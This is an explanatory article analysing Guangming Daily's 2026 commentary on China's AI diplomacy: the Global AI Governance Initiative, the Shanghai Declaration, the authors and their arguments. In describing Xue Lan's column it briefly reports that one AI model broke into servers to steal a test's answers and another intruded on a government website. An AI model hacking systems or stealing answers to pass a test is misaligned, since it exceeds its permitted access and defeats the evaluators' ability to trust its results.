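# Guangming Daily on China's Global AI Governance Initiative and AI diplomacy

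## What is Guangming Daily, and who writes its commentary on AI diplomacy?

Guangming Daily (光明日报, roughly "Enlightenment Daily") is a national Chinese Communist Party newspaper, published in Beijing and aimed mainly at intellectuals, including academics, teachers, scientists and people who work in culture. In the second half of 2026 it ran a lot of commentary on China's AI diplomacy, meaning the proposals China has made since 2023 for how countries should govern artificial intelligence together. The first was the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative"), a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Professors and researchers at state institutes sign this commentary, not the paper's own journalists.

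A professor writing in a Party newspaper can restate policy and try to shift it slightly in the same article. Readers need some knowledge of how the paper works to tell the two apart.

### The newspaper and its website

The China Democratic League, one of the small parties that the Communist Party recognises, founded *Guangming Daily* on 16 June 1949 with the approval of the Party's Central Committee. Control of the paper later changed, according to State Media Monitor's *Guangming Daily* (2025, revised August 2026), a profile from a group that tracks government control of news outlets. The recognised parties became joint sponsors in January 1953, and the Central Committee took over in November 1982. Since August 1994 the paper's publisher has been a public institution directly under the Central Committee, which leaves management to its Central Publicity Department, the Party's propaganda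 department.

The paper came under political control well before 1982. According to Lingua Sinica's *Guangming Daily*, a profile by researchers who study Chinese media, 18 of the paper's staff were officially labeled "rightists" in the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, including the editor-in-chief, Chu Anping. The Party's propaganda and United Front departments then began to supervise the paper directly.

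Among the central Party papers, Guangming Daily ranks below People's Daily, the Central Committee's main organ, and has a narrower remit of education, science, culture and ideas. Its most famous article, "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", appeared on 11 May 1978 and helped open the debate before China's reform era. The senior leader Hu Yaobang had reviewed the text, and the Central Party School had run it in an internal journal the day before, so State Media Monitor disagrees with readers who take its publication as a sign of editorial independence. That assessment seems right, and an unusual argument in the paper's AI articles probably has someone's permission too.

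The Party-state also funds the paper, at least in part. The tender for its first domestic newsprint purchase of 2026, worth about 106 million yuan, lists public funds as the source. The paper reports a circulation above one million and usually prints sixteen pages on weekdays. *Original Source*, a note by CSIS, the Washington think tank that translates some of the paper's articles, says that government bodies, enterprises and state universities widely receive it. The circulation figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a million people chose to buy the paper.

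The newspaper's website, Guangming Online (光明网), dates from 1998 and is easy to confuse with the newspaper, because it publishes both republished print articles and its own journalists' reports on similar-looking pages. The source line of a republished article names Guangming Daily, and the article often ends with the print date and page. The source line of the site's own reports names only the site. Guangming Online's *法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景* (2026) ("Rule of law safeguards AI for good") is one of the site's own reports, published on 6 November about a legal forum in the town of Wuzhen. It is signed by two Guangming Online reporters and has no print page, so citing it as the newspaper's opinion would be a mistake. It also includes a wider range of speakers than the printed commentary, among them a Laotian vice-minister, an Indonesian official and a compliance manager from the Chinese technology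 company Tencent.

### The columns and their authors

The opinion column Guangming Forum (光明论坛) published Xue Lan's *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* (2026) ("Building institutions for global AI governance") and Zheng Qinghua's *贯通创新、治理和共享 护航人工智能行稳致远* (2026) ("Linking innovation, governance and sharing"). Xue is a senior professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and dean of its Institute for AI International Governance. Zheng is Party secretary of Tongji University in Shanghai and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

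The study column 学思践悟 (roughly "study, reflect, practise, understand") takes a theme from Party doctrine and works through it under two to four headings. Its authors come from further down the academic ladder, and from further outside the capital:

- Ding Yihao (2026), in *协同推进全球人工智能伦理治理* ("Jointly advancing global governance of AI ethics"), signs as a professor in the School of Marxism at Northeastern University in Shenyang.
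- Ai Zhiqiang and Zhu Lingling (2026), in *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* ("Closing the intelligence divide"), are a professor and a lecturer at Huzhou Normal University in Zhejiang province.
- Jiang Yong (2026), in *人工智能治理的伦理意蕴* ("The ethical meaning of AI governance"), lectures in the School of Marxism at Nanjing Normal University.

Special Focus (特别关注) pages carry commentary on a current event or theme. Both writers work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body for the social sciences. Wang Junsheng, who wrote *让人工智能技术更好造福人类社会* ("Making AI benefit human society better") (2026), is a researcher at the academy's institute for Asia-Pacific and global strategy. Liao Fan, who wrote *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理* ("Advancing global AI governance together") (2026), directs its Institute of World Economics and Politics.

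AI diplomacy also turns up in news reports, where journalists do the writing and the opinions belong to officials and delegates.

Of these eight authors, only Xue has AI in his job title. Wang, Liao and Ai hold posts at centres for the study of Xi Jinping's political thought, and Ding and Jiang belong to schools of Marxism. So most of the eight have a professional duty to explain what the leadership thinks.

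| Date (2026) | Author | Column | Page | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Wang | Special Focus | 7 | Xi's speech of 17 July |
| 7 August | Zheng | Guangming Forum | – | Xi's speech |
| 9 September | Liao | Special Focus | – | The state of the world, then Xi's speech |
| 11 September | Jiang | 学思践悟 | – | The state of the world, then Xi's speech |
| 15 October | Xue | Guangming Forum | 2 | Two intrusions by AI models |
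| 20 October | Ding | 学思践悟 | 6 | Ethical risks, then a question from Xi's speech |
| 19 November | Ai and Zhu | 学思践悟 | 6 | Xi's speech |

These seven articles are the main evidence for how the paper argues about AI diplomacy. (A dash means the print page is unknown.) All appeared in the four months after 17 July 2026, when Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference, the annual Shanghai event where China presents its AI industry and governance proposals. They are therefore poor evidence for how the paper wrote about the Initiative in 2023 or the Shanghai Declaration in 2024.

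### How an article gets into the paper

Guangming Daily's own *孙明泉同志事迹材料* (2026), a tribute to Sun Mingquan, who heads its theory department, describes some of the process. Its praise is weak evidence, but the practical details are useful. The department plans, selects and edits theory articles, and looks for subjects where the central leadership's guidance, practice on the ground and the paper's own character overlap. It produces eight academic weeklies, on subjects from philosophy to think tanks. Its special pages on Xi's thought have run more than 1,200 articles since the Party congress of October 2022. University schools of Marxism use many of the theory articles as study material, and officials use them to learn the Party's current doctrine.

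That last point explains much about the style, because students and officials who read an article to learn the correct formulation want it near the top.

The paper also knew Xue before he wrote for Guangming Forum in October. In March 2026 its theory department helped interview more than twenty prominent scholars, including Xue, for a series on the social sciences, though a different desk may well run Guangming Forum.

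The National Planning Office of Philosophy and Social Sciences' call for articles (2012) invited grant holders and other scholars to write for special pages in Guangming Daily. The office, which awards state research grants, asked for articles of 2,000 to 3,000 characters with a clear viewpoint and plain, concise language. The AI articles of 2026 are about that length or slightly shorter, which leaves room for one quotation and three or four headed points but little evidence. They have no footnotes, and Wang gives no source for his claim that users have downloaded Chinese open-source models more than ten billion times.

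Publication in Guangming Daily also brings some prestige. In 2018, a Wuhan University website announced that the paper had carried in full *Building socialism with Chinese characteristics*, an article by Zeng Lingliang (2018), one of the university's law professors.

### How a piece is built

Wang's article, published two days after the speech it discusses, is the clearest example. In his first sentence, he gives the date and occasion of the speech and quotes Xi as saying that countries should put people first, make AI a force for common prosperity and security, and together build a "just and reasonable" system of global governance. In the second, he lists the speech's four headings and presents them as China's solution (中国方案) to the intelligence divide, the gap between countries in computing power, data, models and skills.

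He doesn't set out the problem until the next paragraph, when the reader already knows that the answer will come from China. He mentions biased algorithms, misuse of the technology, a handful of Western companies that dominate the infrastructure, and unnamed countries that treat technology as a matter of national security. The rest of the article gives the answer in four numbered parts, each pairing a principle with a list of things China has done.

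Zheng, Liao and Jiang quote the same sentence of Xi's speech near the start of their articles. Wang, Liao and Jiang each begin a sentence with identical Chinese wording about the accelerating changes in the world and a new round of technological revolution. Wang and Liao also use the same words to describe China as a country always committed to providing international public goods in AI. They probably all drew on the same official texts, as careful authors in their position would, rather than copying from one another.

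The pattern also appears in People's Daily, where *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026) ("Three paths by which China leads global AI governance"), published on 26 August, starts from the four headings of the same speech. It extends to subjects other than AI. Zeng wrote about international law but opened by praising a speech by Xi on philosophy and the social sciences. Unlike Guangming Daily, People's Daily also publishes commentary under collective pen names, such as He Yin, the byline on one of its early articles about the Initiative. The Guangming Daily articles were written by real people with posts and reputations, so we can ask what each of them added.

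### What an author can add, and what is usually missing

After the opening, the commentaries vary in content. Zheng writes as an engineer and argues that whether society can adopt an AI system depends more on the lowest level of performance it reliably maintains than on its best laboratory result. Jiang cites Marx on machines as products of the human hand and brain. Ai and Zhu begin their own argument with individual users, whose thinking may narrow when algorithms show them what they already like, and then extend it to countries.

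Xue writes the most freely. He opens with a foreign AI model that broke into a platform's servers in July and stole the answers to a test, and another model that broke into a government website. He mentions Xi's speech in his second paragraph as one event among several. Like Wang, he later presents China's position under the speech's four headings, but he adds technical proposals of his own. His seniority and the column probably both help, since an opinion slot on page 2 is less like a textbook than a study column on page 6.

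Commentary of this kind seldom criticizes Chinese policy. Wang, Xue, Ding, and Ai and Zhu do not name a fault in any Chinese proposal, though Xue and Ding come close. Xue writes that none of the existing international mechanisms has produced satisfactory results, and Ding complains that global AI ethics depends heavily on soft documents such as initiatives and declarations. China has issued one of each, so a reader could apply the criticism to China, but neither Xue nor Ding does so.

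In their articles, Wang and Xue blame others, mostly without naming them. They name the United States only as China's partner in talks. When they discuss export controls or technological blocs, they refer to the culprits as "individual countries" (个别国家) or use a similar phrase. Neither article includes opposing views. The only foreign figure whose opinion Wang reports is the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who agrees with Xi.

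Research on Party newspapers helps explain this caution, though it measures something slightly different. Stanford SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice* summarises a 2025 study by Hannah Waight, Yin Yuan, Margaret Roberts and Brandon Stewart of about 11 million newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022. They looked for "scripted" articles, which the central authorities order many papers to print, by finding near-identical articles that appeared on the same day in at least ten of 46 local Party and commercial newspapers. They checked the results against more than a thousand leaked propaganda directives. In Party papers, the scripted share rose from 6.1% to 7.8% over the decade, and on their front pages it rose from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021. Diplomacy was the most scripted subject, at 40.6%.

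The study covers local papers and ends before the Initiative existed, and a professor's signed article is not a script in this sense. Two other news sites did republish Wang's and Ding's articles on the day they appeared, but they credited Guangming Daily or its website, and two is far fewer than ten. The study's setting is still relevant because Chinese newspapers have the least independence when they write about diplomacy. A scholar's signed article is therefore one of the likelier places to find an idea that did not come from the central authorities. The shared sentences in Wang, Liao and Jiang suggest that even there, such an idea will be expressed in official vocabulary.

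### The diplomacy, October 2023 to November 2026

The articles refer constantly to the events below, usually without explanation. Wang and Xue supply most of the dates from 2024 onwards.

- 18 October 2023: the Initiative, with the date from AGORA's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy. Xi announced it at the third Belt and Road Forum, as He Yin (2023), in *China voices to lead global AI governance*, reported.
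- November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, in Britain. On 15 November Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI. Global Times' *Leading experts hail China's initiative on AI governance* (2023) has both.
- May 2024: joint declaration by China and France on AI and global governance.
- July 2024: UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building, which China proposed, and the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, issued at the World AI Conference. The Chinese news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) reported the two together.
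- September 2024: China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All.
- 26 July 2025: China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The same month China proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, as China Daily's *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025) noted.
- 23 September 2025: AI+ International Cooperation Initiative. Premier Li Qiang presented it in New York, according to China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025).
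- May 2026: Xi and US President Donald Trump agree on a government dialogue about AI.
- June 2026: Chinese white paper on global governance.
- 6 July 2026: first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva.
- 16 July 2026: signing of the agreement that founds the World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai.
- 17 July 2026: Xi's speech at the World AI Conference.
- Mid-September 2026: US–China government dialogue on AI.
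- 4 November 2026: legal forum of the World Internet Conference, Wuzhen, the subject of Guangming Online's report.

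## What do the Initiative and the Shanghai Declaration say, and how does the paper present them?

China issued the Initiative alone. It has a three-paragraph introduction and eleven points, but no signatories, deadlines or budget, and nobody is assigned to check whether countries follow it. The official English version introduces the points with "we would like to suggest the following", so none of them is binding, even on China. Some points describe how a particular group, such as companies that develop AI, should behave, while others only set goals for countries.

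### The Initiative

According to the introduction, countries should "put equal emphasis on development and security". Hardly any government would object to that, but a country trying to catch up in AI can quote the phrase to anyone who wants safety to come first.

The clearest duty is that those who supply AI products and services to other countries should respect the receiving country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. The Chinese text also requires them to accept that country's legal jurisdiction. The English version omits this requirement, which matters because a foreign company can follow local law and still refuse to answer to a local court. In the same point, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs.

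The Chinese and English versions also differ on equal rights. In the Chinese, all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In the English, they "should have" equal rights, which sounds more like a goal than an existing right. China then calls for open-source AI. It opposes exclusive groups drawn along ideological lines, as well as barriers that countries create through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". China does not name any country, but the United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before Xi's announcement.

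The Chinese text describes the obstruction as "malicious" (恶意), a word missing from the English. On a strict reading, the Chinese wording covers less, because a government that restricts exports, including China's, can always claim a legitimate purpose.

The points on safety are mostly aims. The text says countries should promote a testing system based on risk levels, but it doesn't list the levels, say who would do the testing or set a consequence for a model that fails. It is firmer about developers, who should make AI more explainable and predictable and make sure it always stays under human control, though it doesn't define control. On military AI, it says countries, especially major powers, should take a "prudent and responsible attitude", but it doesn't rule out any weapon.

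Other points cover privacy, ethics reviews and bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. The English version mentions the "rights and interests of humanity" but never uses the phrase "human rights".

In the eleventh point, China says it wants developing countries to have more say and to receive assistance, but does not specify how much assistance. It also supports discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI. This is a small commitment, because a country can support discussions for years without agreeing to any particular institution.

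China was still using the Initiative in November 2025, when it submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology, as UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) shows.

### The Shanghai Declaration

The issuer of the Shanghai Declaration is less clear. According to China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024), the city released it during the World AI Conference. A report on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, also places the release at the conference but names no issuer. Huanqiu listed that year's conference hosts as six central ministries and agencies, two national science bodies and the Shanghai government.

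The wording adds to the confusion because it resembles an agreement between governments but doesn't identify "we". Seven sentences in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) begin with "We agree", and others with "We resolve" or "We decide". At the end, "we" look forward to positive responses from governments, companies and scientists, which would be odd if governments had already signed. The safest reading is that the Chinese hosts were speaking for themselves. The Declaration is no more binding than the Initiative, though its verbs are firmer than the Initiative's "suggest".

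It has five parts: AI development, safety, the governance system, public participation and literacy, and quality of life. Much of the content comes from the Initiative, with these main differences:

| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving countries | Suppliers respect their sovereignty and laws | Suppliers respect their laws, social systems and values; no mention of "sovereignty" |
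| Barriers | Opposes exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures | "Avoid technical barriers" |
| Open source | Calls for it | Not mentioned |
| Military AI | Prudent and responsible attitude | Not mentioned |
| Human control | AI always under human control | Human decision-making and supervision |
| Bias against groups of people | Names ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender | Only a phrase about "discriminatory and exclusive data training" |
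| Jobs | Not mentioned | Watch and reduce the effects on employment |
| Public role | Welcomes individuals' contributions | Public consultation and social surveys |
| United Nations | Discuss a new institution | "Main channel" for governance |

Most of the omitted material was contentious, especially the complaints about blocs and coercion. The hosts probably wanted a text that foreign companies and officials could welcome at a trade event.

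The additions are more practical. They include smart applications in manufacturing, logistics and mining, a fair distribution of AI infrastructure, and shared practices for testing and certification. The Declaration also supports the "free and orderly flow of data in accordance with the law". That legal condition limits the promise considerably, since Chinese law restricts which data can leave the country.

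Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, describes the Declaration as developed to extend and implement the Initiative's principles. The Declaration does extend them, for example to jobs and public consultation. It does less to implement them, because most of the new passages also state aims without specifying who should carry them out.

### From the two texts to the white paper of June 2026

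The evidence for how Guangming Daily treated these texts begins only in June 2026. People's Daily wrote about the Initiative in 2023 and the Shanghai conference in 2024, but its wording doesn't show how Guangming Daily described them. A November 2023 article by He presented Xi's announcement as a demonstration of China's leading role. A People's Daily (2024) article published on 9 July, five days after that year's World AI Conference opened, called the conference an important step in implementing the Initiative. It described the forums, exhibitions and attendance but didn't mention the Shanghai Declaration.

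By June 2026 the official account of China's AI diplomacy was well established, and it did not visibly include the Declaration. On 17 June the State Council Information Office published a white paper of more than 20,000 characters on global governance. Xinhua's *中国政府发布关于全球治理的白皮书* (2026) ("China publishes a white paper on global governance") explains that the white paper's main subject is the Global Governance Initiative, a broader proposal that Xi made in September 2025. Its name is easy to confuse with the AI Initiative's.

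AI takes up only part of the white paper. The government lists the misuse of AI among new threats to security and calls for AI that is beneficial and widely shared. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, described China's record on AI at the launch, in remarks reported by Science and Technology Daily's *中国政府发布白皮书，推动人工智能全球治理* (2026) ("White paper promotes global AI governance"). He said China had been first to issue the Initiative (率先发布), which set a direction of beneficial, controllable and fair AI. He also listed the UN resolution on capacity building, the capacity-building plan, cooperation through groups such as BRICS, eight years of World AI Conferences and the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *重磅白皮书展现改革完善全球治理的大国担当* (2026) ("White paper shows a major country's responsibility"), published the next day, has a shorter version of the same list,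 and neither version includes the Declaration.

Guangming Daily discussed the white paper on 20 June in *为人工智能全球治理贡献中国方案* (2026) ("Contributing a Chinese solution to global AI governance"). The article first reports the white paper's publication, then quotes its statement that global governance is a common cause bearing on human well-being, a sentence Xinhua's summary had also used. Guangming Daily was therefore already building AI commentary around an official text a month before Xi's speech.

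The keywords attached to a copy on People's Daily's website give some idea of the rest of the article, though they don't show what it argues. They include capacity building, "small circles" (小圈子, a hostile term for exclusive groups of countries), "correction" and an "AI act", probably the European Union's. Another keyword refers to an initiative on AI governance by scientific societies, which sixteen Chinese organizations drafted earlier in 2026. That text cites the Global AI Governance Initiative in its first paragraph and repeats its language about the common well-being of humanity. So by 2026 Chinese institutions were writing their own initiatives modelled partly on Xi's.

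Xue writes in October that China has consistently advocated keeping AI under human control. He does not name the Initiative, but his Chinese phrase for this matches the Initiative's word for word. Although he may have taken the phrase from a more recent speech, his claim of consistency is accurate on this point.

### Wang's list of documents

Wang, writing in July 2026, calls China the leader of global AI governance. He cites four steps as evidence, in chronological order: the rules on generative AI of July 2023, the Initiative of October 2023, the Action Plan of July 2025, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement was signed three days before his article appeared. The order suggests steady progress from domestic rules to global principles, then a plan, then an institution. Wang claims that every step except the Action Plan was a first of some kind.

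He describes the generative AI rules, formally the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, as the world's first. That is defensible if he means the first binding national rules written specifically for generative AI, since the EU adopted its much broader AI Act only in 2024. But the measures are regulations issued by government departments, not a law passed by the legislature, and China's rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images and voices, had already taken effect in January 2023. The measures are also an odd starting point for a history of diplomacy, because they regulate services offered to the public in China and place no obligations on other countries.

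The claim about the Initiative is weaker. Wang and Zhou both use the words 率先发布, which can mean "was first to issue" or, more loosely, "took the lead in issuing". Xinhua's *中国为推进人工智能全球治理和国际合作贡献智慧力量* (2026) ("China contributes to global AI governance and cooperation"), dated four days before Wang's article, uses the same words.

The claim that the Initiative came first is literally true only if the category is narrow. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. A short undated essay on the website of South China University of Technology mentions both texts before discussing the Initiative, and doesn't claim that China came first. The Initiative did precede the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed, by about two weeks. That declaration was also called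 a "world-first", a label Global Times repeated. Wang could reasonably have called the Initiative one of the earliest comprehensive proposals by a single government, but used the official phrase instead.

Whether the new organization is the "first" depends on what counts as an intergovernmental organization. Governments founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, but without a treaty.

Wang says only that the Action Plan calls on all parties to advance AI development and governance together, which could describe almost any of these documents. The full text, published by Xinhua as *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has thirteen points and is more practical than the Initiative. It covers digital infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and the use of AI by public bodies, and it restores the support for open source that the Shanghai Declaration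 had dropped. On safety, it keeps the Initiative's idea of testing by risk level and adds the sharing of information about threats. Despite its name, it doesn't assign tasks to particular countries or set deadlines.

In *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the plan as the start of a new stage, in which institutions, capacity building and projects replace proposals of principle. Wang's sentence lists the plan as the third step but does not describe it as the start of a new stage.

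The list includes nothing between October 2023 and July 2025. Wang puts the July 2024 UN resolution elsewhere in his article, under a heading about the UN, and the September 2024 capacity-building plan under one about sharing technology. Moving the plan breaks the sequence, because China Daily had presented it in 2025 as the practical measures that put the Initiative into effect. Wang also omits the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, an initiative on open-source cooperation and the second version of China's AI safety framework, all of which Yao and colleagues include. These omissions are understandable in a four-item list in a newspaper article.

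The article never mentions the Shanghai Declaration, although Wang was writing about the same annual conference that had produced it two years earlier. Zhou and Xinhua had left it out as well, so he was probably following the official choice of which documents to mention. That choice may reflect rank, since Xi announced the Initiative himself, while the Declaration came from a conference and had no clear author. The Declaration also lacks the Initiative's language on sovereignty and blocs, which makes it less useful to a writer who wants to blame other countries for the state of AI governance.

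The last step on the list, the World AI Cooperation Organization, also departs from the second, the Initiative. In the Initiative, China supported discussing an AI institution within the UN framework, but the organization is based on a separate agreement that governments signed in Shanghai. Wang doesn't mention the change.

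## How does the paper argue for sovereignty, development rights and the Global South?

Three of the seven articles, by Wang, by Ding, and by Ai and Zhu, deal mostly with the gap between rich and poor countries, and they make roughly the same argument. A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models, which lets them shape the rules for everyone else. The Global South (developing countries as a political group, in which China includes itself) therefore needs resources and a say in the rules, and China is offering both.

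None of the three articles uses the word "sovereignty" (主权), although the Initiative does. The idea still appears in complaints about foreign control and in calls for countries to build their own AI capabilities.

### Concentration and power over rules

Wang makes the most aggressive version of the argument, accusing the Western companies that dominate AI infrastructure of "digital colonialism" and "algorithmic colonialism". He doesn't define either term or give an example. Writers who use the term "digital colonialism" usually mean that foreign companies take data and profits out of poorer countries and leave them dependent, much as colonial powers did with raw materials.

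Wang then draws on Marxist theory to argue that advances in AI reflect deeper changes in who owns and controls production. He says the gap between North and South widens if a few owners of capital monopolise the technology, but that AI can help all countries develop if everyone shares it. In his account, Western AI tends to follow the "logic of capital" and seeks maximum profit, while Chinese AI has always served the public interest.

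That contrast is hard to defend, because companies build most of China's leading models too. In People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) ("Chinese models lead the global open-source ecosystem"), a reporter writes that a company can give a model away and still earn money from cloud services, agent platforms and customisation. Even in Guangming Daily, Ding wants governments to correct the ethical imbalances that arise from the pursuit of profit in markets. He is writing about companies in general and does not exempt Chinese ones.

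Ding's account of concentration is broader than Wang's. He writes that computing power, data, foundation models and top talent are gathering in a few developed countries and leading technology firms, which makes it harder for small companies, research institutes and developing countries to take part. Some poor, elderly and disabled people are also shut out. He fears that a monopoly over technology will become a monopoly over the right to develop it and over rule-making. This is the paper's argument for development rights, the claim that every country is equally entitled to develop, use and benefit from AI. For Ding, selling AI products in more places doesn't satisfy that right if people still lack the resources to use them productively.

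The evidence for concentration is strong. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, finds that only 32 countries host the data centres needed for advanced AI development, while more than 150 have none. Africa and South America have almost none. The same report finds that American and Chinese companies together operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organizations use for AI, but Wang criticizes only the Western share.

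The articles give less evidence for the claim that concentration brings power over rules. Wang writes that "algorithmic power" is displacing traditional governing bodies, and that a few Western countries are using data and technical standards to reshape global governance. Ai and Zhu make the more moderate claim that developed countries have a bigger say in discussions of standards and regulations because they have more computing power, data and capital. None of the three articles gives an example of a rule that a developing country had to accept for this reason. The link is plausible, but a large market also brings power over rules. The European Union has far fewer leading AI developers than the United States or China, yet foreign companies must obey its AI Act if they want to sell there. China also has a large market, but most developing countries don't.

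If supplying the technology gives a country power over the rules, China gains that power as it supplies more models, training and infrastructure. This is a bigger problem with the argument, and Wang, Ding, and Ai and Zhu don't discuss it.

### What developing countries are supposed to need

Ai and Zhu have the most detailed answer, in three parts: knowledge, capacity and shared rule-making.

The Guangming Daily article starts with knowledge because it treats the intelligence divide as partly a gap in understanding. It says leading countries already know a good deal about AI's strategic value, uses and regulation, while many developing countries are still learning its basic principles. Because markets alone won't fix this, the article suggests policy dialogues, training for officials and businesspeople, teacher exchanges, shared courses, and public lectures by scientific societies. This is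 the most condescending part of the article, because it presents developing countries mainly as pupils and says little about what they might already know, for example about their own languages or public services.

The part on capacity is better. Ai and Zhu want developing countries to get help with network access, cheap cloud computing, and computing centres suited to each country's conditions. They also want these countries to collect, process and manage their own data, so that it becomes useful at home. They say applications should fit local industries and needs, such as village schools and medical care. They don't estimate what this would cost or suggest who should pay.

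They warn that countries may refuse to recognise one another's safety standards, which would leave separate "islands" of regulation. They propose equal participation in rule-making, with the UN as the main channel and the new World AI Cooperation Organization coordinating. Several of the other channels they recommend, including the Belt and Road Initiative and the Digital Silk Road, are Chinese programmes.

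Ding's proposals overlap with these but begin with domestic measures. He wants public computing, data and model services for small firms and less developed regions, and AI products that elderly and disabled people can use. He would base regulation on risk, with strict market entry rules and regular ethics reviews in medicine, finance, education and government services. Internationally, he asks for training, technical aid and shared regulatory tools, so that poorer countries can supervise AI as well as use it. Without people able to test the models, a country that gets them cheaply gains little control over them.

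### Legal authority and independence

In this debate, "sovereignty" can mean either legal authority or independence. Legal authority lets a government apply its own law to the AI services used on its territory, even when the provider is foreign. Independence means the country can keep using or building AI if a foreign supplier cuts it off. A government might regulate foreign chatbots strictly and still lack the computing power to run a replacement.

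The Initiative's requirement that suppliers obey the receiving country's laws is mainly about legal authority. Ding comes closest to this subject in Guangming Daily. He points out that the developer and the operator of an AI system often fall under different jurisdictions, which makes it hard to decide who is liable and to enforce the decision. He wants governments to warn one another of risks, help with evidence and settle where each one's jurisdiction ends. He says countries may regulate differently but can't use national conditions as an excuse to breach basic ethical standards. This is notable in a Party newspaper, since governments often defend their use of technology by appealing to national conditions. He doesn't suggest who would decide whether a government had breached those standards.

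Ai and Zhu write mostly about independence, which they describe as a capability for autonomous development (自主发展能力). Wang's main evidence that China helps with this is its open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt the models themselves. Chinese articles usually call these models "open source".

Open-weight models give users some independence. Once a university or ministry runs one on its own machines, the developer can't switch it off or see what people ask it. Users can also retrain it. People's Daily reports that AI Singapore, a national programme, built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

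But a downloaded model still needs hardware. Small models run on ordinary computers, while the largest need a data centre, which most countries don't have. Those countries would have to rent one, probably from an American or Chinese company. Rai (2026) reports in Bloomberg that Alibaba already distributes Qwen through its own cloud to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa. Those customers depend on Alibaba for the service, but they can leave more easily than users of a closed model because another provider can run the same model.

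Chips are a harder problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all of the world's AI computing power depends on a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan. China has started to find a way around this. People's Daily reports that in June 2026 the Chinese company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese hardware. This makes China more independent. A country that makes no advanced chips gains a possible second supplier, which is useful in negotiations, but it still depends on foreign chips.

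The models also carry political content. The 2023 Chinese rules that Wang recommends as a reference for developing countries require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models with such rules in mind. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The center belongs to a rival government, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the result points in the direction one would expect from the rules. Users can change this behaviour, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided. But retraining takes skill and money, and users first have to notice that something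 is missing.

Open-weight models protect a country against losing access to a model it already has. They help much less with chips and data centres, and they can carry another government's political limits. The Guangming Daily articles cover the protection against losing access but don't mention the political limits.

### Wang's figures and China's promises

Wang writes that 92% of the world's spending on AI research and development is in North America, East Asia and Europe. He gives no source, and it isn't clear whether he means spending by companies, governments or both. Other measures make the figure plausible but don't confirm it. Firstpost, an Indian news site, cites a UN report in which the United States accounts for about 73% of corporate AI spending in 2024. Draux finds in *Research on artificial intelligence* that most developing regions contribute under 5% of AI research.

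Wang uses the 92% figure oddly. East Asia includes China, so the figure puts China among the countries that hold the resources. Wang criticised monopoly earlier in the article, but here he writes that the leading countries are also the key suppliers of global governance, and moves on to China's talks with the United States and its declaration with France. Over the course of the article, China moves from the side of the excluded to the major powers.

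The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had already reported his figure of 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight models on 28 April. An official at China's industry ministry repeated it on 20 July, the day after Wang's article, as Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reports. In late November, People's Daily still reported that downloads had passed 10 billion, crediting the same ministry. The real total must have grown in those seven months, so people seem to be repeating a milestone rather than a current count.

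Independent data support the claim that Chinese models lead. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened the gap. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Qwen alone had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Qwen's cumulative total across all platforms was above 3 billion. But download counts don't measure the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same model many times. The 10 billion figure also doesn't show how many downloads came from developing countries, which Wang's argument depends on.

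The remaining figures are promises from Xi's speech of 17 July. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) lists them: 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centres with six groups of countries, and help for 30 countries in using MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

The 5,000 places work out to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight people per country if shared equally among roughly 130 developing countries. That could make a difference in a small ministry, but it is too few to give a country an AI workforce.

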